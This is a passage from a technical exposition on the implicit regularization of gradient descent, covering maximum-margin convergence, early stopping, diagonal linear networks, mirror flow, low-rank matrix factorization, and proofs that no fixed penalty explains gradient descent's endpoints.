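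The inequality still gives useful error bounds. For these three kinds of regression, Paik and colleagues bound the prediction error of early-stopped gradient descent, relative to the best weights of length at most b, by order b√(d/n), up to logarithms. They derive the same rate for ridge. For exponentiated gradient descent, the bound is of order √(b log d / n), where b now limits the divergence from the starting weights. It depends on the number of weights only through its logarithm and matches the rate for the explicit divergence penalty. The bounds apply to new targets at the training inputs and do not require the model to be correct. They are looser than the best results for particular problems, since the error of well-specified linear regression can shrink like d/n.

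Upper bounds with matching rates do not show that either method is better, and Wu and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison depends on the closed-form solutions of linear regression. They leave open how early-stopped mirror descent compares with the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, when only a few true weights are nonzero.

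## Where gradient descent converges: minimum length, maximum margin, sparsity and low rank

In least squares, gradient descent run to convergence ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. The proof requires a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights and a model that is linear in the trained weights. Classification with the logistic loss violates the first condition and neural networks violate the second, and either violation changes the penalty that gradient descent implicitly applies.

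### Classification and the maximum margin

In two-class problems the targets are labels yᵢ = +1 or −1, and a linear model predicts the sign of w·x. Let mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive when the model classifies example i correctly. The *logistic loss* is the average of ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) over the training examples. The data are *separable* if some w makes every mᵢ positive. This is always the case when no input is a linear combination of the others. Scaling up such a w lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity. The loss therefore has no minimizer, and so no shortest one.

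The predicted classes, however, depend only on the direction of w. The *margin* of a direction is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training input, which equals the smallest value of mᵢ/‖w‖. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin, for any starting point and any step size small enough for training to be stable. The hard-margin support vector machine finds the same direction explicitly, by minimizing ‖w‖² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every example.

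The main argument uses the tail of the loss. When every mᵢ is large, the logistic loss is almost e^(−mᵢ), and the negative gradient is almost

(1/n) Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ) yᵢxᵢ.

Suppose the direction of w converges. The mᵢ then all grow in proportion to ‖w‖, and so do the gaps between them. An example whose mᵢ is larger by 10 contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the gradient. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*, still affect the weights, and w becomes a positive combination of their vectors yᵢxᵢ. The solution ŵ of the explicit problem satisfies the same condition, and because that problem is convex, no other direction does.

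To complete the proof, Soudry and colleagues show that the direction does settle. They find

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows at most like ln ln t. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/ln t.

An example with one training input, x = (1, 2) with label +1, shows how slowly the direction converges. Here ŵ = (0.2, 0.4). If gradient flow starts at (3, 0), the part of the weights perpendicular to x, (2.4, −1.2), never changes, just as in least squares. Unlike in least squares, the part along x grows without bound and eventually becomes much larger than the perpendicular part. The angle between w and ŵ starts at 63 degrees and falls to 45 degrees by t ≈ 77, but it reaches 10 degrees only at t ≈ 10¹⁴, when the loss is about 10⁻¹⁵. The starting point therefore affects the direction throughout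 any training run of realistic length, even though it has no effect on the limit.

The implied penalty depends on how the model and the loss are set up. Many classifiers add a constant b to w·x. Gradient descent trains b like any other weight, so it implicitly minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine leaves b unpenalized. The loss's exponential tail matters too: Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work in which losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin. For losses with exponential tails, Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that as the strength of an explicit ridge penalty goes to zero, the solution approaches the same direction. The endpoint claim therefore holds for classification with the squared length as the penalty, but only for the direction of the weights.

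### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks whose output f(w; x) is multiplied by c^D when all the weights are multiplied by c > 0. A network with D layers has this property if it has no bias terms (constants added inside the layers) and uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The *normalized margin* is the smallest value of yᵢf(w; xᵢ) over the training examples, divided by ‖w‖^D, so scaling the weights by c does not change it.

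The normalized margin itself can fall for short periods, but a smoothed version cannot. For the exponential loss S = Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ), it is

ln(1/S) / ‖w‖^D,

and the two versions converge as the weights grow. Once S is below 1, every training example is on the correct side, and a short calculation proves that the smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow.

1. Homogeneity gives w·∇mᵢ = D·mᵢ. The squared length therefore grows at the rate 2D Σᵢ mᵢe^(−mᵢ), which is at least 2D·S·ln(1/S), because no mᵢ is smaller than ln(1/S).
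2. The loss S falls at the rate ‖dw/dt‖². This is at least the square of the rate at which the length ‖w‖ grows, since the remaining motion only turns the weights.
3. Combining the two bounds gives −dS/dt ≥ D·S·ln(1/S)·(d ln‖w‖/dt). Dividing by S·ln(1/S) shows that ln ln(1/S) grows at least D times as fast as ln‖w‖, so the ratio ln(1/S)/‖w‖^D cannot fall.

Equality holds only when the direction of the weights stays fixed, so any change of direction increases the smoothed margin. Lyu and Li then show that every limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (first-order optimality) conditions for minimizing ‖w‖² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1.

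For a linear model these conditions guarantee the largest margin. In a deep network the constraints are not convex, so a point that meets the conditions need not have the largest margin, even locally. Lyu and Li note that examples with a suboptimal final margin are easy to construct. The theorem identifies the explicit problem but does not guarantee that training solves it. For ReLU networks, it applies only under gradient flow, because the version for finite steps requires a smooth model.

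In their experiments, the margin of convolutional networks on MNIST kept growing after the networks had fitted the data, even with bias terms, which the theorem excludes. At a constant step size of 0.01, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). When they raised the step size as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin reached about 0.0012. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the input.

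### What early stopping adds in classification

Growing weights can raise the loss on new data even as classification improves. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without an explicit penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled. In their theory, the loss on any held-out example that ŵ misclassifies grows like ln t, so the validation loss eventually rises even if there are few such examples. They advise choosing the stopping point by validation error, not validation loss.

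This advice is sound only if the predicted class is all the user needs. A logistic model also assigns the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and as the weights grow, almost all of these probabilities approach 0 or 1. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities approach the true ones as n grows. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration when the inputs are Gaussian and a logistic model with fixed true weights generates the labels, which are therefore noisy. The inputs vary in at least n directions, so the training data are separable even though the population is not.

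For every such problem, some stopping time provably makes the expected logistic loss on new data approach the best possible value as n grows, so stopped gradient descent is calibrated. If training continues forever, the expected loss goes to infinity and the error in the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant.

The proof of the positive result uses the previous section's inequality, which compares the stopped weights with an arbitrary point z. It sets z to the true weights, or to a truncated version if they are infinitely long, and stops training as soon as the training loss falls to L(z). One step earlier the loss was still above L(z), so the inequality implies that the weights, which started from zero, were within ‖z‖ of z. The stopped weights therefore fit the training data as well as z does and are at most about twice as long, so standard error bounds for short weight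 vectors apply. Because this stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, the theorem guarantees good results only for a well-tuned stopping time.

Shrinking the weights after training might easily repair poor calibration, so Wu and colleagues also study classification error, which does not depend on the weights' length. They consider problems in which the inputs vary in about n ln n directions but only a few carry signal. With high probability, *every* classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate at least order 1/√(ln n) above the best possible rate. To bring this excess below ε, the number of examples must grow exponentially in 1/ε². Under weak conditions, early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. For instance, if the i-th largest variance falls like 1/i² and the true weights have finite length, their bounds limit its excess error to about n^(−1/3).

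The lower bound shrinks to zero, so it does not prove that the maximum-margin classifier fails outright. Wu and colleagues conjecture a constant lower bound for that classifier, especially when the variances decay fast. Other researchers have proved benign overfitting for it under particular conditions, but the results do not conflict because they concern different problems.

Early stopping also stays close to an explicit ridge penalty here. On separable data, the angle between the gradient descent weights at time t and the ridge weights with penalty λ goes to zero, since both approach the maximum-margin direction. With a suitable matching of λ to t, the distance between them also goes to zero if the support vectors that enter ŵ with positive coefficients span all the inputs. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues give an example with two inputs, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂),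 both labelled +1, where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both inputs lie on the margin, but ŵ is a multiple of the first alone, and the distance grows at least like the iterated logarithm of the weights' length. The gap is still tiny relative to the weights at any practical scale.

### Squaring the weights

A different change to the setting keeps the squared loss and the linear predictions but trains other variables. Take the two-weight example again, with x = (1, 2) and target 5, and write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ². Gradient flow on u gives

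duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ, and so dwᵢ/dt = −4wᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ.

Each weight now changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so large weights move fast and tiny ones hardly move.

If both uᵢ start at α, then ln(w₁/α²) and ln(w₂/α²) stay in the ratio 1 to 2, because the gradient of L with respect to w is a multiple of x. So w₁ = α√w₂ throughout, which together with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 determines the endpoint. For α = 1 the flow ends near (1.35, 1.82), and for α = 0.01 it ends near (0.016, 2.49). The endpoint for α = 0.01 is close to (0, 2.5), which has only one nonzero weight and the smallest sum of weights among all nonnegative solutions. The shortest solution is (1, 2).

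The flow on w is a *mirror flow*, the limit of mirror descent as the step size shrinks to zero. Dividing the equation for wᵢ by 4wᵢ gives

d/dt (¼ ln wᵢ) = −∂L/∂wᵢ,

which has the mirror-flow form d∇φ(w)/dt = −∇L(w) with the convex function φ(w) = ¼ Σᵢ (wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ), the negative entropy.

The minimum-length theorem carries over to every mirror flow on least squares. Integrating over time shows that ∇φ(w) − ∇φ(w₀) is a combination of the training inputs. Let w\* be the endpoint and z any other interpolating solution. Since z − w\* is perpendicular to every input, the Bregman divergence D satisfies

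D(z, w₀) = D(z, w\*) + D(w\*, w₀),

which replaces Pythagoras in the original proof. The endpoint is therefore the interpolating solution with the smallest divergence from the start. For squared weights starting at α², this divergence is

¼ Σᵢ [ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/α²) − wᵢ + α² ].

When α is tiny, the term ln(1/α²) dominates, and the penalty is nearly a multiple of the sum of the weights. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues proved in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that if the endpoints converge to an interpolating solution as α goes to zero, that solution has the smallest sum of all interpolating solutions.

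As in least squares, the argument holds for any order in which the flow uses the training examples, but it requires tiny steps. With η = 0.05 and α = 1, gradient descent on u ends near (1.39, 1.81) instead of (1.35, 1.82), because ln w no longer moves exactly along x.

### From squared length to the sum of absolute values

The squared model's weights cannot be negative, and they start at α² instead of zero, so with a large α the flow ends far from the shortest solution. For α = 10, the weights start at (100, 100) and end near (4.58, 0.21). *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems by writing wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and starting every uᵢ and vᵢ at α. This model is equivalent to a *diagonal linear network*, in which each input passes through its own chain of multiplications before the results are added up.

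The penalty again follows from integrating the flow. Let Gᵢ be the integral of ∂L/∂wᵢ over training. Then uᵢ = αe^(−2Gᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(2Gᵢ), so wᵢ = −2α² sinh(4Gᵢ). Equivalently, arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) = −4Gᵢ, and the vector of these values is a combination of the inputs. It is also the gradient of

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Whenever the flow fits the data, it therefore ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest Q. The function q(z) is about z²/4 near zero and about |z| ln|z| for large |z|. When α is large, every wᵢ/α² is small, so Q is roughly proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm (the squared length). As α shrinks, Q becomes proportional to the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values). The table gives the endpoints for x = (1, 2) and target 5.

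| Start α | Final weights | Length | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.49 | 2.51 |

At α = 10, no uᵢ or vᵢ needs to change by more than about half a percent to fit the example. Over such small changes, uᵢ² − vᵢ² is nearly linear in uᵢ and vᵢ, so the minimum-length theorem applies to them. Woodworth and colleagues call this the *kernel regime*, because the model behaves like a linear model on fixed features. At α = 0.01, u₂ grows about 158-fold, and the linear approximation fails. They call the limit of small α the *rich* limit.

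The minimum-length limit is easier to reach than the ℓ1 limit. A moderately large α, polynomial in the problem's parameters, brings the solution close to minimum length. The ℓ1 limit can require an exponentially small α, because the relative difference between Q and the ℓ1 norm shrinks only like 1/ln(1/α²), so halving it requires squaring α. The ℓ1 limit is easy to reach in the two-weight example because (0, 2.5) has a much smaller sum than solutions far from it. When many solutions have nearly the same sum, the remaining difference between Q and the ℓ1 norm can determine which one gradient descent reaches.

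Starting small also slows training, since the gradient vanishes at u = v = 0. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still gives good predictions. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting scales lay right at the edge of the kernel regime.

If the initial sizes of uᵢ and vᵢ vary with i, the penalty at large α becomes a weighted squared length that favours the weights whose uᵢ and vᵢ start larger. At small α the relative initial sizes no longer matter, and the penalty tends to the plain ℓ1 norm.

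The number of hidden units also matters. Woodworth and colleagues studied products UVᵀ of two matrices with k columns each and random starting entries. For a special class of measurements, including those that involve only the diagonal of the product, the starting size of the product multiplied by √k plays the role of α². A very wide model can therefore be in the kernel regime even when its initial predictions are close to zero.

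Gradient flow minimizes the distance the parameters travel in a linear model, but it does not generally minimize the distance that u and v travel here. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty on w that minimizing this distance would imply. It has the same two limits as Q, but unlike Q it approaches the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, so the two penalties differ at every scale between those limits.

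In deeper models, the implied penalty differs more from an explicit ridge penalty. With wᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D and D ≥ 3, the limits are still minimum ℓ1 norm for small α and minimum length for large α, but a polynomially small α is now enough to approach the ℓ1 limit. An explicit ridge penalty on u and v would penalize Σᵢ |wᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparsity more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. Training to the limit with the logistic loss is also associated with this stronger penalty, because the margin in a homogeneous network depends on the length of the trained variables. The same deep model can therefore have different implied penalties for regression and classification.

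### When a rewritten model has a penalty

In the last two examples the flow on w turned out to be a mirror flow, which immediately supplied the penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a general condition under which this happens. Let w = G(u) for any smooth function G, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u. The chain rule gives

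dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w),

while a mirror flow obeys dw/dt = −H⁻¹∇L(w), where H is the Hessian of φ at w. A suitable φ must therefore satisfy H⁻¹ = JJᵀ all along the path. No such φ may exist. Different values of u can give the same w but different JJᵀ, and even if JJᵀ depends only on w, its inverse need not be the Hessian of any function.

Li and colleagues call G a *commuting parametrization* if, for every pair of its components Gᵢ and Gⱼ, moving u along ∇Gᵢ for a time a and then along ∇Gⱼ for a time b leads to the same point as the reverse order. In terms of derivatives, this means that ∇²Gᵢ∇Gⱼ equals ∇²Gⱼ∇Gᵢ for every pair.

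This is sufficient for a penalty because gradient flow on u combines such movements, with speed −∂L/∂wᵢ along ∇Gᵢ. If order does not matter, the final u depends only on the total movement μᵢ along each gradient, so w is a function of the vector μ. Its matrix of derivatives is JJᵀ, which is symmetric and, if J has full rank, positive definite. So w is the gradient of a convex function of μ, and inverting this relation gives μ = ∇φ(w) for some convex φ. Since dμ/dt = −∇L(w), the weights follow a mirror flow.

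Squared weights pass the test because each wᵢ depends only on uᵢ. The model w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ fails it. Starting from u = (1, 0), moving for one unit of time along ∇w₁ and then one along ∇w₂ takes the weights to about (3.09, 7.25), while the opposite order takes them to about (2.54, 2.99). A mirror flow would give the same weights in both cases, so no φ can describe this model for every loss.

When G commutes, φ depends only on G and the starting point, not on the loss. In underdetermined linear regression, the endpoint is then the interpolating solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point. Li and colleagues also prove that the weights converge, which earlier papers had assumed. Their necessary condition is slightly weaker than commuting, so it doesn't quite match the sufficient one. They use Nash's embedding theorem from geometry to prove a converse, that every mirror flow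 is the gradient flow of some commuting parametrization. In principle, then, rewriting the model can produce any penalty that mirror flow can.

### Recovering sparse weights from noisy data

Whether a preference for small ℓ1 norm improves predictions depends on the true weights. In the running example, training with small α recovers true weights of (0, 2.5) almost exactly, but it also ends at (0, 2.5) when the true weights are (5, 0), an equally sparse vector. Chou and colleagues review the exact criterion from compressive sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm recovers every vector with nonzero entries only in a set S if and only if each nonzero vector z with Xz = 0 has a smaller sum of absolute values inside S than outside it. In the example, z is a multiple of (2, −1), so the criterion holds when S contains only the second weight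 and fails when S contains only the first. Random inputs in high dimensions typically meet the criterion for all sufficiently sparse vectors. Woodworth and colleagues note that for Gaussian inputs and r nonzero weights out of d, about r log d examples are enough for the ℓ1 solution, while the minimum-length solution needs a number proportional to d.

With noisy targets, an interpolating solution also fits the noise, so early stopping becomes useful again. To see why, suppose the inputs vary independently and equally in all directions. Each squared weight w then grows independently towards its least-squares value b according to dw/dt = 4w(b − w). Suppose w starts at α² with α = 0.01, and b is 1 for a real signal and 0.1 for a noise coefficient. At t = 4 the signal coefficient has reached 0.999 and the noise coefficient only 0.0005. Plain gradient flow from zero would have brought both to the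 same fraction of b. The lasso's ℓ1 penalty can remove the noise coefficient with a threshold of 0.1, but it also shrinks the signal to 0.9.

Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved a general version of this advantage. They wrote each weight as a product of two trained variables, started both near zero and stopped early. Their assumptions include the restricted isometry property, under which the inputs nearly preserve the length of sparse vectors. If all s nonzero weights are large enough relative to the noise, the error is of order √(s/n), whereas the lasso's usual rate is √(s log d / n) because its penalty shrinks large weights along with small ones. When some nonzero weights are weak, the error of the early-stopped method contains the logarithmic factor for those weights only. Refitting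 by least squares on the weights the lasso selects can also remove the shrinkage, but the lasso needs stronger assumptions to select the right weights.

Deeper models have a wider range of good stopping times and allow a larger initialization. Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Implicit Sparse Regularization* for wᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D at depth D, with finite steps, noise and inputs whose columns have low correlation. A weight near zero grows roughly in proportion to w^(2−2/D), so the noise coefficients stay small for longer as D increases. With a small initialization and a suitable stopping time, the squared error is of order sσ² log d / n, the best rate that any method can guarantee over all vectors with s nonzero entries. The theorem needs a number of examples that grows with s², more than the s log(d/s) that the best methods need, and the allowed step size falls as 1/D².

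### Low-rank matrices and the nuclear-norm conjecture

Many problems involve recovering a matrix M from a few linear measurements. In matrix completion, for example, the measurements are individual entries and the aim is to fill in the others. The counterpart of sparsity is low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values, and the counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues wrote M as UUᵀ and trained U by gradient descent on the squared error. U was square, so the factorization did not limit the rank of M.

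They generated 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 and took 300 random measurements of each, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of this size. Starting near zero and taking small steps, gradient descent on U recovered the matrices well, while gradient descent on M itself fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrices poorly. The nuclear norm of the solutions was close to the minimum, even when there were too few measurements to recover the matrix. They conjectured that if gradient flow starts from any full-rank matrix scaled down towards zero, and the limit exists and fits the measurements, then it has the minimum nuclear norm among all solutions that fit them.

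They proved the conjecture for starts proportional to the identity matrix when the measurements commute. Each measurement sums the entries of M, weighted by the entries of a symmetric matrix Aᵢ, and the measurements commute if AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. Gradient flow from M₀ then gives M = e^A M₀ e^A, where A is a combination of the Aᵢ. All these matrices share eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to the squared-weights case, with the eigenvalues of M in place of the wᵢ. The ℓ1 result from that case becomes a minimum nuclear norm result for M.

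This is a case of the commuting condition of Li and colleagues, because the order of movements affects UUᵀ exactly when the Aᵢ do not commute. Matrix completion generally does not meet the condition, since measurements of single entries usually do not commute. Small movements in alternating order can then push M in directions that no combination of the Aᵢ would produce. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that some sequence of errors could steer the flow close to almost any positive semidefinite matrix, so a proof would have to use the particular errors that arise during training. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) disproved the general conjecture with an explicit 4 × 4 counterexample.

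*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended the experiments to products of three or more matrices. The proof for commuting measurements extends to any depth and still yields the nuclear norm, just as diagonal networks of every depth have the same ℓ1 limit. Explicit weight decay on three or more factors would instead penalize the sum of the singular values raised to a power below 1, which favours low rank more strongly, and it was natural to guess that gradient descent would do the same.

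In the matrix completion experiments, however, the preference for low rank was stronger than the nuclear norm can explain. When few entries were observed, deep factorizations reconstructed low-rank matrices more accurately than explicit nuclear-norm minimization did. The paper attributes this to the path of training. Singular values that start near zero grow at very unequal speeds, and more so with greater depth, so a few become large while the rest are still negligible. In the commuting case, by contrast, training from a very small initialization approaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm at any depth.

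## When no explicit penalty reproduces the result

Gradient flow on least squares, on squared weights and on commuting matrix measurements converges to the interpolating solution that minimizes a known penalty. In general, gradient flow on matrix factorization does not minimize the nuclear norm, and whether some other penalty describes its solution depends on what counts as a penalty.

### A penalty fixed in advance

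A penalty chosen after training is uninformative, because any endpoint minimizes the squared distance to itself. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, point out that such a penalty can express any learning algorithm as penalized training. A constant penalty is also uninformative, since every interpolating solution minimizes it.

The endpoint claim is therefore meaningful only if R(w) is a nonconstant function of the weights, chosen before the data, and if, whenever training from a given start reaches an interpolating solution, no other interpolating solution has a smaller R. The squared distance from the start meets these conditions for all least-squares problems.

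Weaker versions of the claim can still be informative. The value of R at the endpoint may be within a constant factor of its minimum. R may depend on the data in a limited way, for example through a strength λ chosen after seeing them, or through the distribution that generates the examples but not the sample itself. Or R may describe the endpoint for most data sets and starting points.

To rule out a fixed penalty R, one can find two data sets that share two interpolating solutions, a and b. Suppose training ends at a on one data set and at b on the other. If training minimized R among interpolating solutions, then R(a) ≤ R(b) and R(b) ≤ R(a), so R(a) = R(b). Enough such pairs force R to be constant.

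### Norms that grow as the loss falls

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) tested whether norms can explain implicit regularization, using a 2 × 2 matrix M with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The data give three of the entries, and training has to fill in x. The model is a product of D ≥ 2 matrices that are large enough not to restrict the rank of M.

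Every solution has determinant −1 and nuclear norm √(x² + 4), so the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0. For any other norm, a solution whose norm is close to the minimum has x in a bounded interval. The same is true of quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker triangle inequality.

Gradient flow does something else if the starting matrix has a positive determinant. Razin and Cohen assume a *balanced* start, in which neighbouring factors satisfy Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ. The speed at which a singular value of M changes then contains the factor σ^(2−2/D), where σ is the singular value itself. The exponent is at least 1, so σ can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time, and the determinant never changes sign. If m₁₂, m₂₁ and m₂₂ are the current values of the three fitted entries, then throughout training

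x·m₂₂ > m₁₂·m₂₁.

As the loss falls, the right side approaches 1 and m₂₂ approaches 0, so |x| must grow without limit. Once all three errors are at most 0.01, |x| is at least 0.99²/0.01 ≈ 98, and once they are at most 0.001, it is at least 998. Every norm and quasi-norm of M grows at least in proportion to 1/√L.

Meanwhile M approaches rank 1. The singular values of a solution multiply to 1, so no exact solution has rank 1, but at x = 98 they are already about 98 and 0.01. Razin and Cohen therefore use the *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. It falls from 2 at x = 0 towards 1 as |x| grows. Minimizing a norm therefore favors small |x|, while minimizing effective rank favors large |x|, and gradient flow makes |x| grow.

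A random initialization whose entries are independent and symmetric about zero has a positive determinant with probability one half. Shrinking the initialization does not change the determinant's sign. The theorem assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen prove only for two factors whose initial product is αI with α at most 1. In their experiments, gradient descent with small steps showed the predicted growth, but each run eventually departed from the common curve. The growth went furthest with three or more factors, small steps and small balanced initializations.

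Razin and Cohen also construct an example that does not require the weights to grow to infinity, by changing the known zero to a small number. If that number is 0.01, a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with a determinant of 0.01x − 1 ≥ 0, so x is at least 100. The nuclear norm is then above 100, while the solution with x = 0.01 has a nuclear norm of 2.

This version does not rule out every explanation based on norms. The solution with x = 100 has rank 1 and the smallest nuclear norm among solutions whose determinant is not negative. The nuclear norm alone fails here because gradient flow cannot cross to solutions with negative determinant, but a norm combined with a constraint on the determinant's sign would still fit the result. The 4 × 4 counterexample in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* avoids this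 objection because it uses the symmetric model UUᵀ, whose eigenvalues can never be negative.

### One ReLU neuron

Razin and Cohen rule out norms of the product matrix, but R could be some other function. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, rule out every function for a smaller model, a single neuron that predicts max(0, w·x) and is trained on the squared loss. If the nonlinearity were strictly increasing, each target would determine w·x exactly, and gradient flow would end at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point, as in least squares. But ReLU outputs zero for every negative w·x, so a target of zero does not determine w·x.

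Each data set has the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) for some γ ≥ 0, with targets 16, 18 and 0. For every γ, all weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit the data, and the one with the smallest norm has s = 0. Gradient flow started from zero ends at s = 0 if γ = 0, but at about −0.04 if γ = 1, −0.11 if γ = 2 and −0.21 if γ = 5.

The cause is a temporary error on the third input. The other two inputs at first push w₂ up, which makes the neuron's output on the third input positive. The resulting error pushes both w₂ and w₃ down. Later w₂ becomes negative and ReLU sets the output on the third input to zero. From then on that input contributes no gradient, and since the others have a zero in the third coordinate, w₃ stops changing. A larger γ lowers w₃ further before this happens.

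These data sets share the solutions (5, −1, s), so a fixed penalty R must have the same value at (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −c), where c ≈ 0.04. That value cannot exceed R(5, −1, s) for any other s ≤ 0. The rest of the proof extends this equality to the whole space.

1. Rotating the inputs rotates the path of the weights, and scaling the targets scales it. So R(w) = R(w + v) for every nonzero w and every v perpendicular to w with length ‖w‖·c/√26. Also, R(w) ≤ R(w + βv) for every β ≥ 0.
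2. Two nearby points w and w′ of equal length can reach a common point w + v = w′ + v′, so R(w) = R(w′). R therefore depends only on length.
3. Adding v multiplies the length by a fixed factor above 1 and leaves R unchanged. Repeating this gives the same value of R at arbitrarily large lengths.
4. By the inequality in step 1, R never falls as length grows. It must therefore be constant between those lengths too, and so everywhere except possibly at w = 0.

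The theorem covers gradient flow in three or more dimensions that starts exactly at zero and fits the data exactly. It also requires an exact minimizer, and the result depends mostly on this condition. At γ = 5, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution.

Vardi and Shamir prove that, for any nonlinearity that never decreases, including ReLU, gradient flow that converges to an interpolating solution ends at most twice as far from its starting point as the closest such solution, w\*. For each example x, the prediction and w·x never differ from their values at w\* in opposite directions. The distance to w\* therefore never grows, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of 2. Standard bounds on the error for new data need only a limit on the length of the weights, so they still apply.

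Vardi and Shamir also study a network with one hidden neuron, which predicts v·max(0, w·x) and trains both v and w. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so if the weights start near zero, the two layers keep nearly equal norms. A penalty can express this balance, but they show that any such penalty must have the same value at all balanced weights except zero. The result relies on an assumption about the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, which they support with simulations. Larger networks contain this one as a special case, so no fixed penalty for them could express a general preference for short or sparse weights.

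### Can a penalty explain performance on new data?

Dauber, Feder and colleagues ask in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) whether an implied penalty explains why stochastic gradient descent finds weights that predict well. They work in *stochastic convex optimization*, where each example contributes a convex loss with bounded slope and the aim is a small expected loss on new examples. Minimizing the training loss alone can fail here. One pass of stochastic gradient descent over n examples, with step sizes of order 1/√n and the weights averaged over all steps, provably comes within order 1/√n of the best expected loss.

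R is rejected as the implied penalty if some other weights have a smaller R than the output of stochastic gradient descent and no greater training loss. A two-weight example illustrates the main idea. Let the loss at w be half the smallest value of (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v) over all points v = (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, where Σ has 1 on its diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The minimizers form a horizontal half-line, and (0, 1) is the closest of them to the start at zero.

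Gradient flow first moves up and to the right, because the off-diagonal entries of Σ couple the two weights. At t = ln 3, w₁ has reached 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.19. After that the gradient is vertical, and the flow ends at (0.19, 1). Suggala and colleagues had already found this sideways drift in gradient flow, and Dauber and colleagues prove it for fixed step sizes.

If the loss is instead half the squared distance to the whole line w₂ = 1, gradient flow goes straight to (0, 1). Both endpoints minimize both losses, so R must have the same value at each. The point halfway between them also minimizes both losses, and a strongly convex R would be smaller there, which is a contradiction. To cover other penalties, Dauber and colleagues replace the half-line with a segment, adjust its length to move the endpoint, and rotate the picture. They exclude only penalties that are constant away from zero or that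 penalize isolated points but not their neighbours.

All examples in these problems are identical, so the result holds for full-batch gradient descent too. It depends on problems designed to defeat a given R. Kale and colleagues find it somewhat unsatisfactory because the output can miss the smallest R by a tiny amount, so stochastic gradient descent might still approximately minimize a penalized loss. They also note that in this setting training with a suitable ridge penalty reaches the same 1/√n rate, even if it reaches different weights.

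Dauber and colleagues then let R depend on the distribution but not on the sample. In their construction the weights form many independent pairs, and each example acts on one random pair. A coin toss decides which of two directions the pair moves in, and both directions lead to a region where both possible losses are flat. The two landing points differ by order η in each pair. Across about n pairs, this gives a distance of order η√n, which is constant for η of order 1/√n.

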